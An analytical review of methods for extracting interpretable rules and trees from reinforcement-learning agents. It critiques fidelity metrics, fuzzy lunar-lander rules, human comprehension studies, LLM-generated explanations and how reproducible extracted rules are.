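With 16 rules against 16 leaves, the fuzzy rules match the teacher 21 percentage points more often than the tree. This doesn't show whether fuzzy rules are better than trees, because each leaf outputs two constants, while each fuzzy rule computes its two outputs with linear formulas of nine numbers each. The 16 fuzzy rules contain 544 numbers and the tree 62. A tree with linear leaves, like the one Bastani and colleagues tried on cart-pole, would show how much of the advantage comes from the formulas and how much from the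 fuzzy rules' gradual boundaries.

Araballi and colleagues don't report the tolerance they used for matching actions. If the errors roughly follow a bell curve, the fidelity and squared error of each surrogate imply a tolerance between 0.06 and 0.1. Even a tolerance this small can hide important errors. In Gymnasium's continuous lander, the main engine is off at any setting below 0 and runs at half power or more above 0. Settings of −0.02 and 0.02 would therefore count as a match, although only 0.02 fires the engine, while −0.9 and −0.2 would count as a mismatch even though both leave it off.

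The validation states may also be an easy test. A landing takes a few hundred steps, so 5,000 decisions come from perhaps 10 to 20 landings. If the validation states come from the same landings as the training states, most of them nearly duplicate a training state.

Araballi and colleagues report no returns for their surrogates. The only evidence of how the rules behave in flight is the DTW distances, which cover neither the four-rule nor the eight-rule set.

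### Three metrics for explanations

Fuzzy Rule Activation Density (FRAD) measures how strongly a single rule dominates the average. It is the sum of the rules' squared shares of the total firing strength. If one rule has 90% of the total and another has 10%, FRAD is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. FRAD is 1 if only one rule fires and 1/N if N rules fire equally.

FRAD averages 0.814 for the 16 triangular rules and 0.723 for the 16 Gaussian rules, and Araballi and colleagues conclude that triangular sets give more focused explanations. The difference is statistically significant (p < 0.001) but modest in practice. With two active rules, these averages mean that the stronger rule has about 90% of the weight with triangular sets and 83% with Gaussian sets. Their worked example doesn't fit the formula. Two rules fire at about 0.7 and 0.28, which gives a FRAD of 0.59, but they report 0.89.

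Because FRAD uses only shares, it is also 1 when a state barely satisfies one rule, with a firing strength of 0.001, and no other rule fires. A state can therefore score high even when the rules hardly cover it.

Fuzzy Set Coverage (FSC) is meant to detect such gaps. For each input, it takes the value's highest membership in any rule's fuzzy set, then averages these memberships over inputs and states. The scores are high, at 0.933 for the 16 triangular rules and 0.974 for the 16 Gaussian rules. But FSC picks the best rule separately for each input, so it can be high even if no single rule covers the state.

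Suppose a rule set has only two rules, "IF the pole leans right AND swings right" and "IF the pole leans left AND swings left", with triangular sets that don't overlap. A pole that leans right and swings left can have full membership in "leans right" from one rule and in "swings left" from the other, which makes its FSC 1. But one condition in each rule fails completely, so both firing strengths are 0. The weighted average then divides zero by zero, and Araballi and colleagues don't explain what their surrogate does in that case.

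A rough calculation suggests that such gaps could be common. If an input follows a bell curve within a cluster, 86.6% of its values lie within 1.5 standard deviations of the centre. If the six inputs other than the leg contacts vary independently, only 0.866⁶, or 42%, of a cluster's states meet all six conditions of that cluster's rule to any degree. Neighbouring rules may cover some of the rest. Reporting the share of states in which no rule fires would show directly how common the gaps are.

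Action Space Granularity (ASG) is the variance of the constants b across the rules, meant to show whether the rules prescribe different actions. It is 0.173 for the 16 triangular rules and 0.126 for the 16 Gaussian ones. However, b is a rule's output when every input is 0, which may be far from the states where the rule fires. For example, the formulas 0.2x + 0.3 and −0.2x + 0.7 have different constants, but both give 0.5 at x = 1. Comparing the rules' outputs at their own cluster centres would test variety better.

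### "Less is more"

Cutting the number of triangular rules from 16 to 4 raises fidelity from 81.5% to 97.8%, above the score of the small neural network that Araballi and colleagues describe as a ceiling. They call this "less is more" and suggest that a few dominant modes govern the teacher's policy, so 16 rules would split these modes or fit noise.

On the three objectives of Ishibuchi's group, the four-rule set dominates every other rule set in the study. It has the highest fidelity, the fewest rules and 32 conditions, compared with 128 for 16 fuzzy rules and at least 64 along the paths of a 16-leaf tree. The absence of the usual trade-off is suspicious, because 16 rules can always do at least as well as 4 on the recorded states. Repeating each of the four rules four times gives 16 rules with the same weighted average and therefore the same actions. The lower fidelity of the 16-rule set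 must therefore come from the way the method finds its rules, and it doesn't show that the teacher's policy is simple.

Noise in the recorded actions can explain very little of the drop. It would also add to the error of the four rules, whose mean squared error is only 0.0007, so the noise variance is at most about 0.0007. As a rule of thumb, fitting p coefficients to n noisy examples adds about p/n times the noise variance to the error on new examples. Sixteen rules have 144 coefficients per action, so with 4,000 training states noise would add at most about 0.0007 × 144/4,000 = 0.000025 to the error, which actually rose by almost 0.005.

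Gaps in coverage are a more plausible cause, since smaller clusters have narrower triangular sets and leave more states without a rule. But membership in a Gaussian set never reaches 0, so the 16 Gaussian rules cover every state, and their fidelity of 81.4% is practically the same as that of the 16 triangular rules. The Gaussian rules' squared error is lower than that of the triangular rules, so gaps may account for some of the error, but it is still more than five times that of the four rules.

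The ridge penalty could cause a drop with both kinds of set. With a single input, ridge regression multiplies the unpenalized slope by S/(S + λ), where S is the weighted sum of squared distances between the recorded inputs and their mean. If S is 6.4 for one large rule and λ = 0.1, the rule keeps 6.4/6.5, or 98%, of the slope. If four rules divide the same range equally, each has a quarter of the states and a sixteenth of the squared distance per state, so S falls to 0.1. Each rule then keeps only half the slope and reacts to changes in the state half as strongly as the teacher. Refitting the 16 rules with a much smaller λ would show whether this happened in the lander.

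The best number of rules for this teacher is also still unknown. Araballi and colleagues describe an inverted-U curve with a peak at four rules, but they tested only 4, 8 and 16, and fidelity fell with each increase. Fewer than four rules might do even better. A single rule would be one linear formula per action, and one formula was enough for each of Li and colleagues' cart-pole agents.

The four-rule result is promising, with a mean squared error of 0.0007, which corresponds to a typical error of about 0.026 on a scale from −1 to 1. The advice to start with a few rules is sensible. The suggestion to use 16 or more rules for detailed debugging is harder to defend, because the 16-rule set gets nearly one decision in five wrong, and a developer could easily mistake its errors for faults in the agent.

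### Rules from the start

Even with a fidelity of 97.8%, the four rules are wrong about one decision in 46, and a reader can't tell which one from the rules alone. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin centres her case against surrogates on this kind of error. She argues that if an explanation agreed with the original model in every case, it would be equivalent to that model and nobody would need the original, so a separate explanation must be wrong somewhere. For high-stakes decisions, she recommends models that people can read directly, and she disputes the common belief that such models have to be less accurate. Araballi and colleagues cite her only for a narrower point about explanations of single decisions, but her main argument also applies to their surrogate.

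Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025) make a similar case for agents in *Self-Interpretable Reinforcement Learning via Rule Ensembles*. They object that explanations produced after training are detached from the agent's decision process and therefore hard to verify, and that different tools or observers can produce different interpretations.

Their alternative is Q-learning with rules in place of a network. Each action has its own list of up to ten sharp rules. Every rule whose conditions hold adds its weight to the action's Q-value, and the agent takes the action with the highest total. In mountain car, for example, one rule subtracts 28.2 from the value of pushing right whenever the car is standing still or moving left. During training, the algorithm repeatedly removes the rule with the smallest weight, refits the others and adds a new rule chosen to reduce the remaining error.

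The table shows average returns over ten runs for five of the seven tasks. The lookup table stores a separate Q-value for every combination of state and action.

| Task | Rule ensemble | Lookup table | DQN | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car | −147.7 | −149.0 | −147.5 | −150.4 |
| Cliff walking | −13.0 | −13.0 | −13.0 | −101.3 |
| Postman, 4 by 4 grid | 34.3 | 34.8 | 23.0 | 24.5 |
| Postman, 7 by 7 grid | 28.6 | 28.2 | 27.3 | −91.6 |
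| Taxi | −21.5 | 10.6 | 3.3 | −64.1 |

The rule ensemble matches or nearly matches the best agent on every task except taxi, where the agent has to collect a passenger and drive to a destination. Yang and colleagues attribute this exception to the fixed number of rules, which they consider too small for such a complex task. But the lookup table also does well on all five tasks, so none of them requires a neural network. The results therefore support Rudin's claim about accuracy for small problems, but do not settle it for tasks with too many states for a table. PPO's poor returns on several tasks suggest that it was not a strong baseline.

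When an agent is itself made of rules, the rules describe it exactly, but they can still be too long to follow. The mountain-car agent printed in Yang and colleagues' paper has 18 rules, whereas Gevaert and colleagues' surrogate for a mountain-car DQN has two. To predict the next action of Yang and colleagues' agent, a reader has to add up the weights of the active rules for each of three actions, and may therefore predict it less reliably than its perfect fidelity suggests. Adding rules also didn't improve the agent on every measure. Of the sizes Yang and colleagues tested in mountain car, 10 rules per action gave the best return, while 50 gave the highest rate of reaching the goal.

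Defenders of surrogates can argue that, for some tasks, good rules can be found only with a neural teacher. Gevaert and colleagues failed to train fuzzy rules inside DQN, but this is weak support for the argument because other algorithms have found compact fuzzy rules for cart-pole without a teacher.

The taxi result is ambiguous too. DQN learned the task much better than the rule ensemble did. Ten rules per action may be too few to represent a good taxi policy, or the algorithm may have failed to find one that fits within that limit. Distilling the DQN, a good teacher, into rules of the same form and number would help to distinguish these explanations, because it would fail in the first case but might succeed in the second.

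Even if training needs a neural teacher, an operator can follow Bewley's advice and discard the teacher once the rules perform well enough. Araballi and colleagues' four rules disagree with the network on 2.2% of decisions, but if the rules controlled the craft instead, these disagreements would no longer make the explanation wrong. Measuring the rules' return would show whether they can land the craft reliably enough to replace the network.

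## How well people understand the rules

To understand a rule list, even a short one, readers must interpret its terms correctly and be able to use it to predict what the agent will do. A computer can count the rules and conditions, but measuring how well people predict the agent requires an experiment.

The tree that Qian and colleagues fitted to a Ms. Pac-Man agent has rules that are easy to follow but hard to interpret. One branch chooses action 7 if feature 13 is above 0.81, feature 7 is at most 1.97 and feature 11 is at most 20.08. Anyone with the feature values can make these three comparisons. But the features come from an image-processing network and have no names, so someone watching the game can't apply the tests or tell how they relate to ghosts or pellets.

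### What structural measures miss

*Interpretability of Linguistic Fuzzy Rule-Based Systems* (Gacto, Alcalá and Herrera, 2011) reviews measures of how interpretable fuzzy rules are. It distinguishes complexity (how much there is to read) from semantics (whether the words keep a clear meaning). Both apply to the rules and to the fuzzy sets that define the words.

| Measure | What it checks | What it misses |
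|---|---|---|
| Number of rules | How long the list is | How the rules interact where they overlap |
| Conditions per rule | How much a reader has to check before applying a rule | The formulas in the consequents |
| Number of inputs and of fuzzy sets per input | How large the vocabulary is | Whether readers know what the inputs are |
| Distinct and ordered fuzzy sets | Whether "low" differs clearly from "medium" and lies below it | Whether "low" covers the values a reader would call low |
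| Coverage | Whether every value belongs to some fuzzy set | Whether any complete rule fires |
| Number of rules active at once | How many rules a reader has to combine | How strongly those rules disagree |

*Crisp complexity of fuzzy classifiers* (2025) gives an example of why counting rules can mislead. A classifier has three rules with one condition each: "IF X₁ is low THEN class 0", "IF X₂ is high THEN class 1" and "IF X₁ is high THEN class 2". Rewriting them with sharp boundaries takes at least six rules. When X₁ is low and X₂ is high, the first two fuzzy rules both apply, and the class depends on which membership is larger. A case where X₁ is low to degree 0.6 and X₂ is high to degree 0.7 goes into class 1, although the first rule read alone would put it in class 0.

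Counting conditions leaves out even more when the rules are of the TSK type. The 16 lunar-lander rules of Araballi and colleagues contain 544 numbers that a reader needs to compute an action. Of these, 256 define the conditions and 288 are in the formulas, which a measure based only on conditions ignores.

Fuzzy sets can also mislead even when they are distinct and properly ordered. Suppose a cart-pole agent always keeps the pole within 2° of upright, and clustering produces sets for "leans left", "upright" and "leans right" centred at −1°, 0° and 1°. These sets pass the usual checks, but most people would describe a pole at 1° as upright. Printing each set's centre and width next to its label would prevent this misunderstanding, but it would make the rules longer.

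### The printed lunar-lander rules

Araballi and colleagues print four of their 16 triangular rules and explain each in a sentence or two. They call the labels and the rule structure intuitive and accessible to non-experts. The table compares their interpretation of the side thrust with its effect in Gymnasium's simulator, where the side thrusters stay off at settings between −0.5 and 0.5.

| Rule | Conditions printed | Main engine | Side thrusters | Araballi and colleagues' reading of the side thrust | Effect in the simulator |
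|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0.36 | 0.71 | Strong push to the right | Thruster fires |
| 3 | 3 | 0.41 | −1.74 | Aggressive push to the right | Opposite thruster fires at full power |
| 10 | 1 | −0.37 | 0.02 | Minimal | None |
| 14 | 2 | 0.20 | −0.08 | Small push to the right | None |

Settings of 0.71 and −1.74 can't both push the craft to the right. If positive means right, as the reading of rule 1 implies, rule 3 pushes a lander that is already far to the left even further left. Araballi and colleagues nevertheless describe rule 3 as an emergency manoeuvre that keeps the craft on the screen. Rule 14 has the same problem with its sign, although in practice a setting of −0.08 doesn't fire the thrusters.

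The value −1.74 is also outside the permitted range of −1 to 1, probably because the printed numbers are the constants in the rules' linear formulas. The teacher's actions stay within the range, so a formula fitted to them should give values roughly within it near the states where its rule fires. Rule 3 applies at a height of about 3, where its output can be far from this constant. For example, if its formula were −1.74 + 0.8 × height, the side thrust at a height of 3.04 would be +0.69. The written explanation could then be right and the printed number misleading, but a reader can't tell without the rest of the formula.

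Rule 10 is printed as "IF θ is POS (∼ 0.20)", where θ is the craft's angle, and it turns the main engine off. The full rule has a condition for each of the eight inputs, so the printed version leaves out seven. The missing conditions can greatly reduce how strongly the rule fires. If the angle fits perfectly and each of the other inputs fits to degree 0.5, the rule fires with a strength of only 0.5⁷, or about 0.008.

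The missing conditions also affect whether the rule looks safe. Araballi and colleagues say an expert would immediately reject a rule that shuts off thrust when the lander is low and moving fast, and that their rules have no such faults. As printed, however, rule 10 shuts off thrust whenever the lander is tilted, at any height or speed. The full rule may well exclude cases where the lander is low and moving fast, but an auditor who has only the printed version can't check.

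The meaning of a label varies from rule to rule because clustering gives each rule its own fuzzy sets. For horizontal position, "NEG" is centred at −0.61 in rule 1 and at −0.76 in rule 3. An upward speed of 0.12 counts as "ZERO" and one of 0.21 as "POS", but nothing printed shows where one label ends and the other begins. Araballi and colleagues describe a height of 1.98 as moderate, but the lander starts at only about 1.4 in the simulator's units.

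The descriptions of the main engine exaggerate some differences and understate others. They call the thrust gentle in rule 14, moderate in rule 1 and strong in rule 3, but the actual power levels are 60%, 68% and about 70%, because the engine never runs below half power when it is on. They call the engine "nearly shut off" in rule 10, when it is completely off.

### Why rules can't be read one at a time

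Even if the labels were correct and every condition were printed, readers would still face a difficulty because the surrogate averages all the rules that fire. Araballi and colleagues give a sample state in which two rules fire with strengths of about 0.7 and 0.28. They argue that an auditor would mainly need to consider the stronger rule, which has 71% of the total weight.

If the two rules were rules 1 and 3, with the side thrusts as printed, the average would be (0.7 × 0.71 − 0.28 × 1.74)/0.98 = 0.01, so the side thrusters would stay off. A reader who looked only at the stronger rule, or who relied on the written explanations of both, would expect a strong push.

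When two active rules push the action in opposite directions, the one that fires more strongly sets the direction only if its firing strength multiplied by its output is larger than the other rule's. In the sample state, the weaker rule sets the direction if its output is more than 2.5 times as large as the stronger rule's. Readers therefore can't predict the action just from knowing which rule dominates, and a measure of dominance such as FRAD can't show whether they would predict it correctly.

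The full calculation is impractical to do by hand. Even if only two rules are active, the reader has to find them among the 16, multiply eight membership values for each, evaluate four linear formulas and average the results. A tree needs no averaging, which may be one reason researchers have used trees in experiments with people.

### Tests of reading the rules

Qian and Zhao tested a Ms. Pac-Man tree on 30 people with training in reinforcement learning. Each participant saw the tree and four game states, and had to name the action the tree would choose in each. Qian and Zhao timed each answer and, at the end, recorded participants' trust in the tree on a scale from 1 to 5. *ReShap* describes the same kind of test with 50 participants.

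One of the four questions listed in *ReShap* gives values of about 6,893 for feature 12, 765 for feature 4 and 6,188 for feature 2. The tree in Qian and Zhao's study checks, in order, whether feature 12 is at most 14,173, feature 4 is at most 2,305 and feature 2 is at most 6,695. All three conditions are true, so the tree outputs action 7. A participant can answer correctly without knowing what any feature represents or how Ms. Pac-Man works.

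Both studies count an answer as correct if it matches the tree, even if the agent would have acted differently. Suppose people read a tree correctly 90% of the time and the tree matches the agent in 80% of the same states. Their answers could match the agent's actions between 70% and 90% of the time, depending on how the two kinds of error overlap. To test whether people can predict the agent, a study would have to compare their answers with the agent's own actions.

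Qian and colleagues say they based the questions in *ReShap* on their new PPO tree, but that tree tests feature 13 first, and none of the questions gives a value for it. The questions fit the tree from the earlier study, so the answers probably don't show how well people can read the new one. Qian and colleagues present the answers as charts without stating an overall accuracy, and had no comparison group using another format. The test therefore gives little support to their conclusion that the method preserves human comprehensibility.

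*An Empirical Evaluation of the Comprehensibility of Decision Table, Tree and Rule Based Predictive Models* (Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues, 2011) compared decision tables, binary trees, ordinary if-then rules and oblique rules, whose conditions use weighted sums of inputs. Participants used these models to classify cases and answer questions about the models. They were fastest, most accurate and most confident in their answers with decision tables, which most also found the easiest to use. Answers were generally slower and less accurate with larger models.

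These results support keeping rule sets small and suggest that layout also matters. The four cart-pole rules from the grid method would fit in a table with two rows for the pole's lean and two columns for its swing. Each cell would also need the rule's certainty grade, since the grades can change the action. But Huysmans and colleagues tested how people use classifiers, so their experiment doesn't show whether tables help people predict a separate agent.

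In *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-Based Models*, Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2020) collected about 3,000 judgements from online workers who compared pairs of rules and said which seemed more plausible. They found that the workers had no strong preference for short rules and, in some subject areas, weakly preferred longer ones. They relate this to biases such as the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a combination of two conditions to be more likely than one of the conditions alone.

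A similar effect could make lunar-lander rule 1, which is printed with six conditions, seem better founded than rule 10, which is printed with one, although both really have eight. But plausibility differs from comprehensibility, since a long rule can persuade a reader and still be hard to apply. A persuasive rule can also be wrong about the agent. Ratings of plausibility or trust therefore can't replace a test of prediction.

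None of these experiments used fuzzy rules, and Araballi and colleagues didn't test theirs on people. It would be useful to ask participants whether each engine will fire in new lander states, giving them the full rules, the printed versions or no rules. Comparing their answers with the teacher's actions would show whether the words help and how much the omissions and the averaging hurt.

### Turning a tree into prose

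Language models can spare people the calculations, but they can't supply meaning that the surrogate lacks. *ReShap* includes a language model's explanation of the Ms. Pac-Man branch described above. According to this explanation, the agent chose action 7 because feature 13 exceeded its threshold while features 7 and 11 fell below theirs. This describes the branch correctly but is no more informative about the game than the branch itself.

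The explanation also includes the claim that the agent recognizes the state as one of high certainty. This is based on the agent having taken action 7 in 75,899 (99.7%) of the 76,141 training states that reached the same leaf. That percentage measures how consistently the agent acted in those states, not how certain it was in any of them. A PPO agent that always took its most probable action would produce the same kind of leaf even if it gave action 7 a probability of only 0.6 every time.

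Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, tested whether explanations written by a language model help people predict an agent's behaviour. Their method uses DAGGER to distil a policy into a decision tree. For each decision, it gives the language model the path from the top of the tree to the leaf, along with a description of the task, an explanation of what the path represents and a few examples. The model then writes an explanation of that decision.

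The main task is a simulated search and rescue mission in which an engineer clears rubble and a medic treats victims. An agent may explore every room first ("search") or deal with rubble and victims as it finds them ("rescue"). Some moves fit both strategies. GPT-4 identified the strategy correctly in 18 of 20 such cases with a search agent when it had the path. It got all 20 wrong both when it had a sample of states and actions instead and when it had neither, because it assumed the agent was following the rescue strategy.

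The path was less useful for identifying an agent's exact goal or next action. When a search agent was still several steps from its destination, GPT-4 identified its strategy in 90% of cases but its exact goal in only 25%. When a rescue agent's current move would complete its goal, GPT-4 correctly predicted the next action in only 40% of cases. Zhang and colleagues explain that the path contains only the rules behind the current action, which often give little information about the next one.

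Their user study had 29 participants, all university students. Each participant watched part of an agent's route, predicted its next move, read an explanation and predicted again. Each explanation came from one of four sources: GPT-4 using the path, GPT-4 using sampled states and actions, a template that put the path directly into words, or a human expert.

Zhang and colleagues report that the odds of a correct prediction with the path-based prose were 4.0 times the odds with no explanation, 14.2 times the odds with the sample-based prose, and 18.1 times the odds with the template. An odds ratio of 4.0 would raise a success rate from 50% to 80%. Participants' accuracy did not differ significantly between the path-based prose and the expert's explanations.

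Together, these ratios suggest that the template's bare path may have been worse than no explanation. If people were right 50% of the time without an explanation and 80% with the prose, an odds ratio of 18.1 between the prose and the template would put them at about 18% with the template. This is only a rough illustration, because Zhang and colleagues didn't test the difference between the template and no explanation, and their statistical controls may make the ratios hard to combine. Still, people predicted much better when a language model interpreted the surrogate's conditions for them than when the template gave them the conditions alone.

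Participants' preferences were a poor guide to which explanations helped them. They clearly preferred the path-based prose to the template, but showed no significant preference for it over the sample-based prose, even though the sample-based prose led to far worse predictions. In interviews, some participants said they had noticed that a sample-based explanation didn't fit the agent's strategy but had still rated it as equal or better, because it could have been true of another agent.

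Prose also introduces a new kind of error, because a language model can add false statements that are not in the tree. Using the path greatly reduced these errors but did not eliminate them. Zhang and colleagues found no significant link between the false statements in an explanation and those the participants marked as false, and concluded that people can't reliably detect them. The evidence for this is weak, because the odds ratio was 1.6 and its standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from about 0.3 to 10. Participants could have had no ability to detect errors or a considerable one.

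The search and rescue strategies were hand-written so that the correct explanations were known in advance. This made them easy to put into words, which may not be true of a policy learned by a neural network. Zhang and colleagues expect their approach to work better for high-level behaviour, such as a robot going to the kitchen, than for detailed velocity commands. Lunar-lander thrusts are closer to velocity commands, so the gain in this experiment may not carry over to them.

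Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their explanations may not represent the agent's decision process, and argue that an explanation only has to be faithful enough to be useful. That standard is reasonable for someone who wants to know which room a robot will enter next. An engineer looking for a rare fault needs a more faithful explanation, because the tree may omit the fault and the prose can make the omission harder to notice. Showing the tree's decision path next to the prose would at least let the engineer check each sentence against the tree, and the tree against the agent.

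## Whether repeated extraction gives the same rules

Extracting rules twice from the same unchanged agent may give two different lists. The differences then come from the recorded states, the algorithm's random choices, or extraction settings such as the number of rules. Consistency, one of the four criteria from 1995, is how similar such lists are. A reader who sees only one list can't tell which of its rules would appear in another extraction.

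### Two ways to compare rule sets

The Dice score measures how much two rule sets overlap as written. It is twice the number of shared rules divided by the total number of rules in both sets, so it is 1 for identical sets and 0 for sets with no rule in common. Bénard, Biau and colleagues (2019) used it in *SIRUS* to test a rule learner designed for stability. Action agreement is the share of states in which two rule sets choose the same action. It is calculated in the same way as fidelity, but with a second rule set in place of the teacher.

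Suppose two extractions from one lunar-lander agent produce these rules for the main engine:

| First extraction | Second extraction |
|---|---|
| IF the left leg is in the air AND the craft falls fast THEN fire | IF the right leg is in the air AND the craft falls fast THEN fire |
| IF the left leg touches the ground THEN do not fire | IF the right leg touches the ground THEN do not fire |
| IF the craft falls slowly THEN do not fire | IF the craft falls slowly THEN do not fire |

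The two sets share only the last rule, so their Dice score is 2 × 1/(3 + 3) = 0.33. But if both legs touched down at the same moment in every recorded landing, the two sets choose the same action in every recorded state, so their action agreement is 100% and their fidelity to the agent is equal.

Each extraction could also have written its whole policy as one rule, such as "IF the left leg is in the air AND the craft falls fast THEN fire, otherwise do not fire". Each policy would still choose the same actions as before, but the two sets would share no rule and the Dice score would fall to 0. The score therefore depends partly on how a method divides a policy into rules, and it is only meaningful for rule sets in the same format.

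A reader of the first set would think that the engine stops because the left leg touches the ground, and a reader of the second would think the right leg is the cause. The record supports neither conclusion, since the network might respond to either leg, to both, or to the craft's height, which is also close to zero at touchdown. The reader can conclude only that the engine stops when both legs land together.

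Querying the agent about a state with only one leg on the ground would narrow this down. If the agent keeps firing with only the left leg down, the first rule set is wrong about that state. Getting the same rules every time would not settle the question, because an algorithm that breaks ties by choosing the first input on its list would always pick the left leg. Consistency is necessary but not sufficient for reading a rule as a fact about the agent.

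In *Approximation Trees*, Zhou, Zhou and Hooker (2018) require a distilled tree to be reproducible only when it is used to explain the teacher. If the tree replaces the teacher, they accept it as an explanation of its own predictions even if chance partly determined its structure.

If one tree tests whether the pole leans more than 2.00° and another whether it leans more than 2.01°, a Dice score based on exact matching counts these as different rules. Bénard and colleagues show that for continuous inputs, two independent samples almost surely give a score of 0 this way. They therefore allow thresholds only at nine values per input, which divide the data into ten equal groups.

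Fuzzy rules also need a convention for when two rules count as the same. Comparing labels is not enough, because "NEG" stood for different values in different lunar-lander rules. One option is to treat two fuzzy sets as the same if their Jaccard index exceeds 0.95, the threshold Gevaert and colleagues use for merging sets. The grid method avoids this problem because a person fixes the fuzzy sets beforehand, so only the actions and certainty grades can vary. If one of the four cart-pole rules had a different action in a second extraction, the Dice score would be 2 × 3/8 = 0.75.

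### Why the rules change

Correlated inputs, such as those for the lander's legs, can replace each other in a rule. If two inputs always have the same value in the record, more data of the same kind will not distinguish them. If they occasionally differ, which one the rule uses depends on how many of those rare states the record includes.

Trees are also sensitive to nearly tied splits. The algorithm chooses the best split at each node, and a slightly different sample can reverse the order of the best two. A different split near the root changes which states reach the nodes below, so the splits at those nodes can change too.

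Zhou, Xu and Hooker (2022), in *A Generic Approach for Reproducible Model Distillation*, calculate how large a sample has to be to prevent such reversals. For two candidate surrogates, the required number of states is

n > 2Z²σ²/d²,

where d is the difference between their average losses, σ is the standard deviation of that difference from state to state, and Z is 1.645 for a 5% risk of reversal. The factor of 2 allows for chance variation in both the original sample and the new one. If σ is 0.3 and d is 0.01, about 4,900 states are enough. If d is 0.001, it takes about 487,000. With more than two candidates, the method adds up the risks of all the possible reversals and enlarges the sample until the total is small enough.

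The formula assumes independent states, so 5,000 decisions recorded from a few landings are equivalent to far fewer than 5,000 independent states. Methods such as VIPER add another source of variation because each tree helps collect the data for the next. A small difference in the first round can therefore change which states are collected in every later round.

Fuzzy rules built from clusters can depend on where the clustering starts. Suppose a cart-pole record has four equally common kinds of state, with a lean of −2 or +2 and a swing of −1 or +1 on scaled inputs. K-means with two clusters can group the states by lean, which puts each state 1 unit from its cluster's centre. But if the starting centres differ only in swing, it groups the states by swing and stops, because each state is then 2 units from its own centre and 2.8 from the other. The resulting rules are about swing instead of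 lean. Trying many starting points and keeping the tightest clusters would give the grouping by lean every time.

Repeated extraction can also give different rules when actions have equal value. In the grid with mud near the centre, for instance, standard CN2 chose at random between up and right in most cells. Ten such cells allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 equally good combinations of actions. This problem affects methods that work from action values or sets of acceptable actions. A method that copies a deterministic teacher's choices doesn't have to break ties, because the teacher has already done so.

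### Evidence from classifiers

Bénard and colleagues compared rule learners on 19 public data sets. They split each data set into ten parts, trained ten models, each leaving out one part, and calculated the share of rules each pair of models had in common. CART, the standard tree algorithm, scored from 0.21 to 1 and averaged 0.51. RuleFit, one of the baselines in *ORCAID*, averaged only 0.32. SIRUS scored from 0.55 to 0.87 and averaged 0.73. Any two of the ten models shared eight-ninths of their training data, so training each model on a new sample would probably have produced lower scores.

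SIRUS grows thousands of trees on random subsamples and keeps only the rules that appear in a large enough share of them. It stops adding trees once a second run on the same data is expected to reproduce 95% of the rules. It predicts by averaging over all the rules, so readers have to combine them, as they do with fuzzy rules. CART was more stable than SIRUS on four data sets, where its trees had only two to four rules. *Interpretable Random Forests via Rule Extraction* (2020) extends SIRUS to numerical outputs, which continuous actions would require.

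These models learned from data, without a teacher. The two studies by Hooker's group are closer to surrogate extraction because they distil one fixed teacher 100 times, although that teacher is a random forest classifier, not an agent. Both studies generate artificial cases, mostly by slightly altering real ones, and label them with the teacher's predictions.

In the 2018 study, Zhou and colleagues compared a fixed sample, nine times the size of the training data, with an adaptive one that could grow to 500,000 cases for each split. The trees had up to five levels of splits, and two trees counted as the same only if both their inputs and thresholds matched. The table shows four of the eight data sets.

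| Data set | Different trees, fixed sample | Different trees, adaptive sample | Runs giving the commonest tree, adaptive sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depression questionnaire | 100 | 6 | 86 |
| Breast cancer | 99 | 6 | 69 |
| White wine | 100 | 25 | 30 |
| Cars | 70 | 41 | 13 |

With the fixed sample, almost every run gave a different tree, yet the trees agreed with the teacher about as often as those from the adaptive sample. In a simulation in the same study, Zhou and colleagues raised the limit on cases per split from 10,000 to a million. All 100 trees were then identical, but their agreement with the teacher, about 95% on average, did not improve significantly.

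The 2022 study extended the approach to other kinds of surrogate, including falling rule lists, which are ordered if-then rules with the highest-risk cases first. Zhou and colleagues started with 1,000 cases and allowed up to 100,000. They limited trees to a depth of three and lists to three rules. Two surrogates counted as the same if they used the same inputs in the same places, even if the thresholds in a tree differed.

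| Data set and surrogate | Commonest structure, 1,000 cases | Commonest structure, enlarged sample |
|---|---|---|
| Mammography, tree | 44% of runs | 100% |
| Mammography, rule list | 21% | 94% |
| Breast cancer, tree | 11% | 94% |
| Breast cancer, rule list | 33% | 100% |

The most common structure in small samples may not be the most common in larger ones. The mammography list that appeared in 21% of runs with 1,000 cases appeared in only 1% with the enlarged samples. In the breast-cancer lists with 1,000 cases, the first rule used the area and radius of the cell nuclei in 33% of runs, area alone in 21%, and area and perimeter in 9%. Radius, perimeter and area are correlated because they measure nearly the same thing, which probably explains why they replaced each other.

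Larger trees are much harder to stabilize. If each split independently has a 5% chance of changing, a tree with seven splits has about a 70% chance (0.95⁷) of staying the same, while a tree with 31 splits has about a 20% chance (0.95³¹). In the 2022 study, enlarging the sample no longer made the breast-cancer trees more stable when their depth could reach seven. Short rule sets are therefore easier to reproduce as well as easier to read.

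How the cases are generated also affects consistency. Zhou and colleagues also tried drawing each input independently, which breaks the correlations between inputs. Trees of depth three became more consistent, but deeper trees did not. For the lander, independent draws would produce states with only one leg on the ground, making it possible to tell which leg the agent responds to, but they would also produce many states that never occur in flight.

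### Evidence from agents

Mern, Krishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretable Local Tree Surrogate Policies*, note that surrogates built with random sampling may represent the same policy inconsistently. Their surrogate is a tree of the actions the agent may take from one starting state. The algorithm simulates the agent many times from that state, groups the outcomes by the agent's next action, and repeats this for each group. In a network-security task, for example, the tree shows that the agent usually keeps scanning one part of the network and cleans a computer only after detecting malware.

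Random sampling can still change these trees. In the standard settings for a grid-world test, a branch grows further only if at least 250 of 1,000 simulations reach it. A branch that the agent follows with probability 0.25 therefore grows further in about half of extractions.

Ties between actions have a similar effect, because the algorithm measures how bad a wrong action is by how much Q-value it loses, and swapping two equally good actions loses none. If up and right are equally good throughout a group, the algorithm creates one node and labels it with the more frequent action. In one extraction, up might be more frequent by 510 to 490, and in the next, right might be more frequent by 505 to 495.

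Mern and colleagues built 2,500 trees for each setting, enough to measure consistency, but they report only the trees' performance and average depth. In the standard settings, the trees did 4.4% worse than the agent on average, with a standard error of 1.0 percentage point. The standard error describes how precisely they estimated that average, and the individual trees could still have had very different branches. The one setting where repeated extraction must give the same tree is a grid world where every move succeeds, because all simulations from one starting state are then identical and the tree is a single path.

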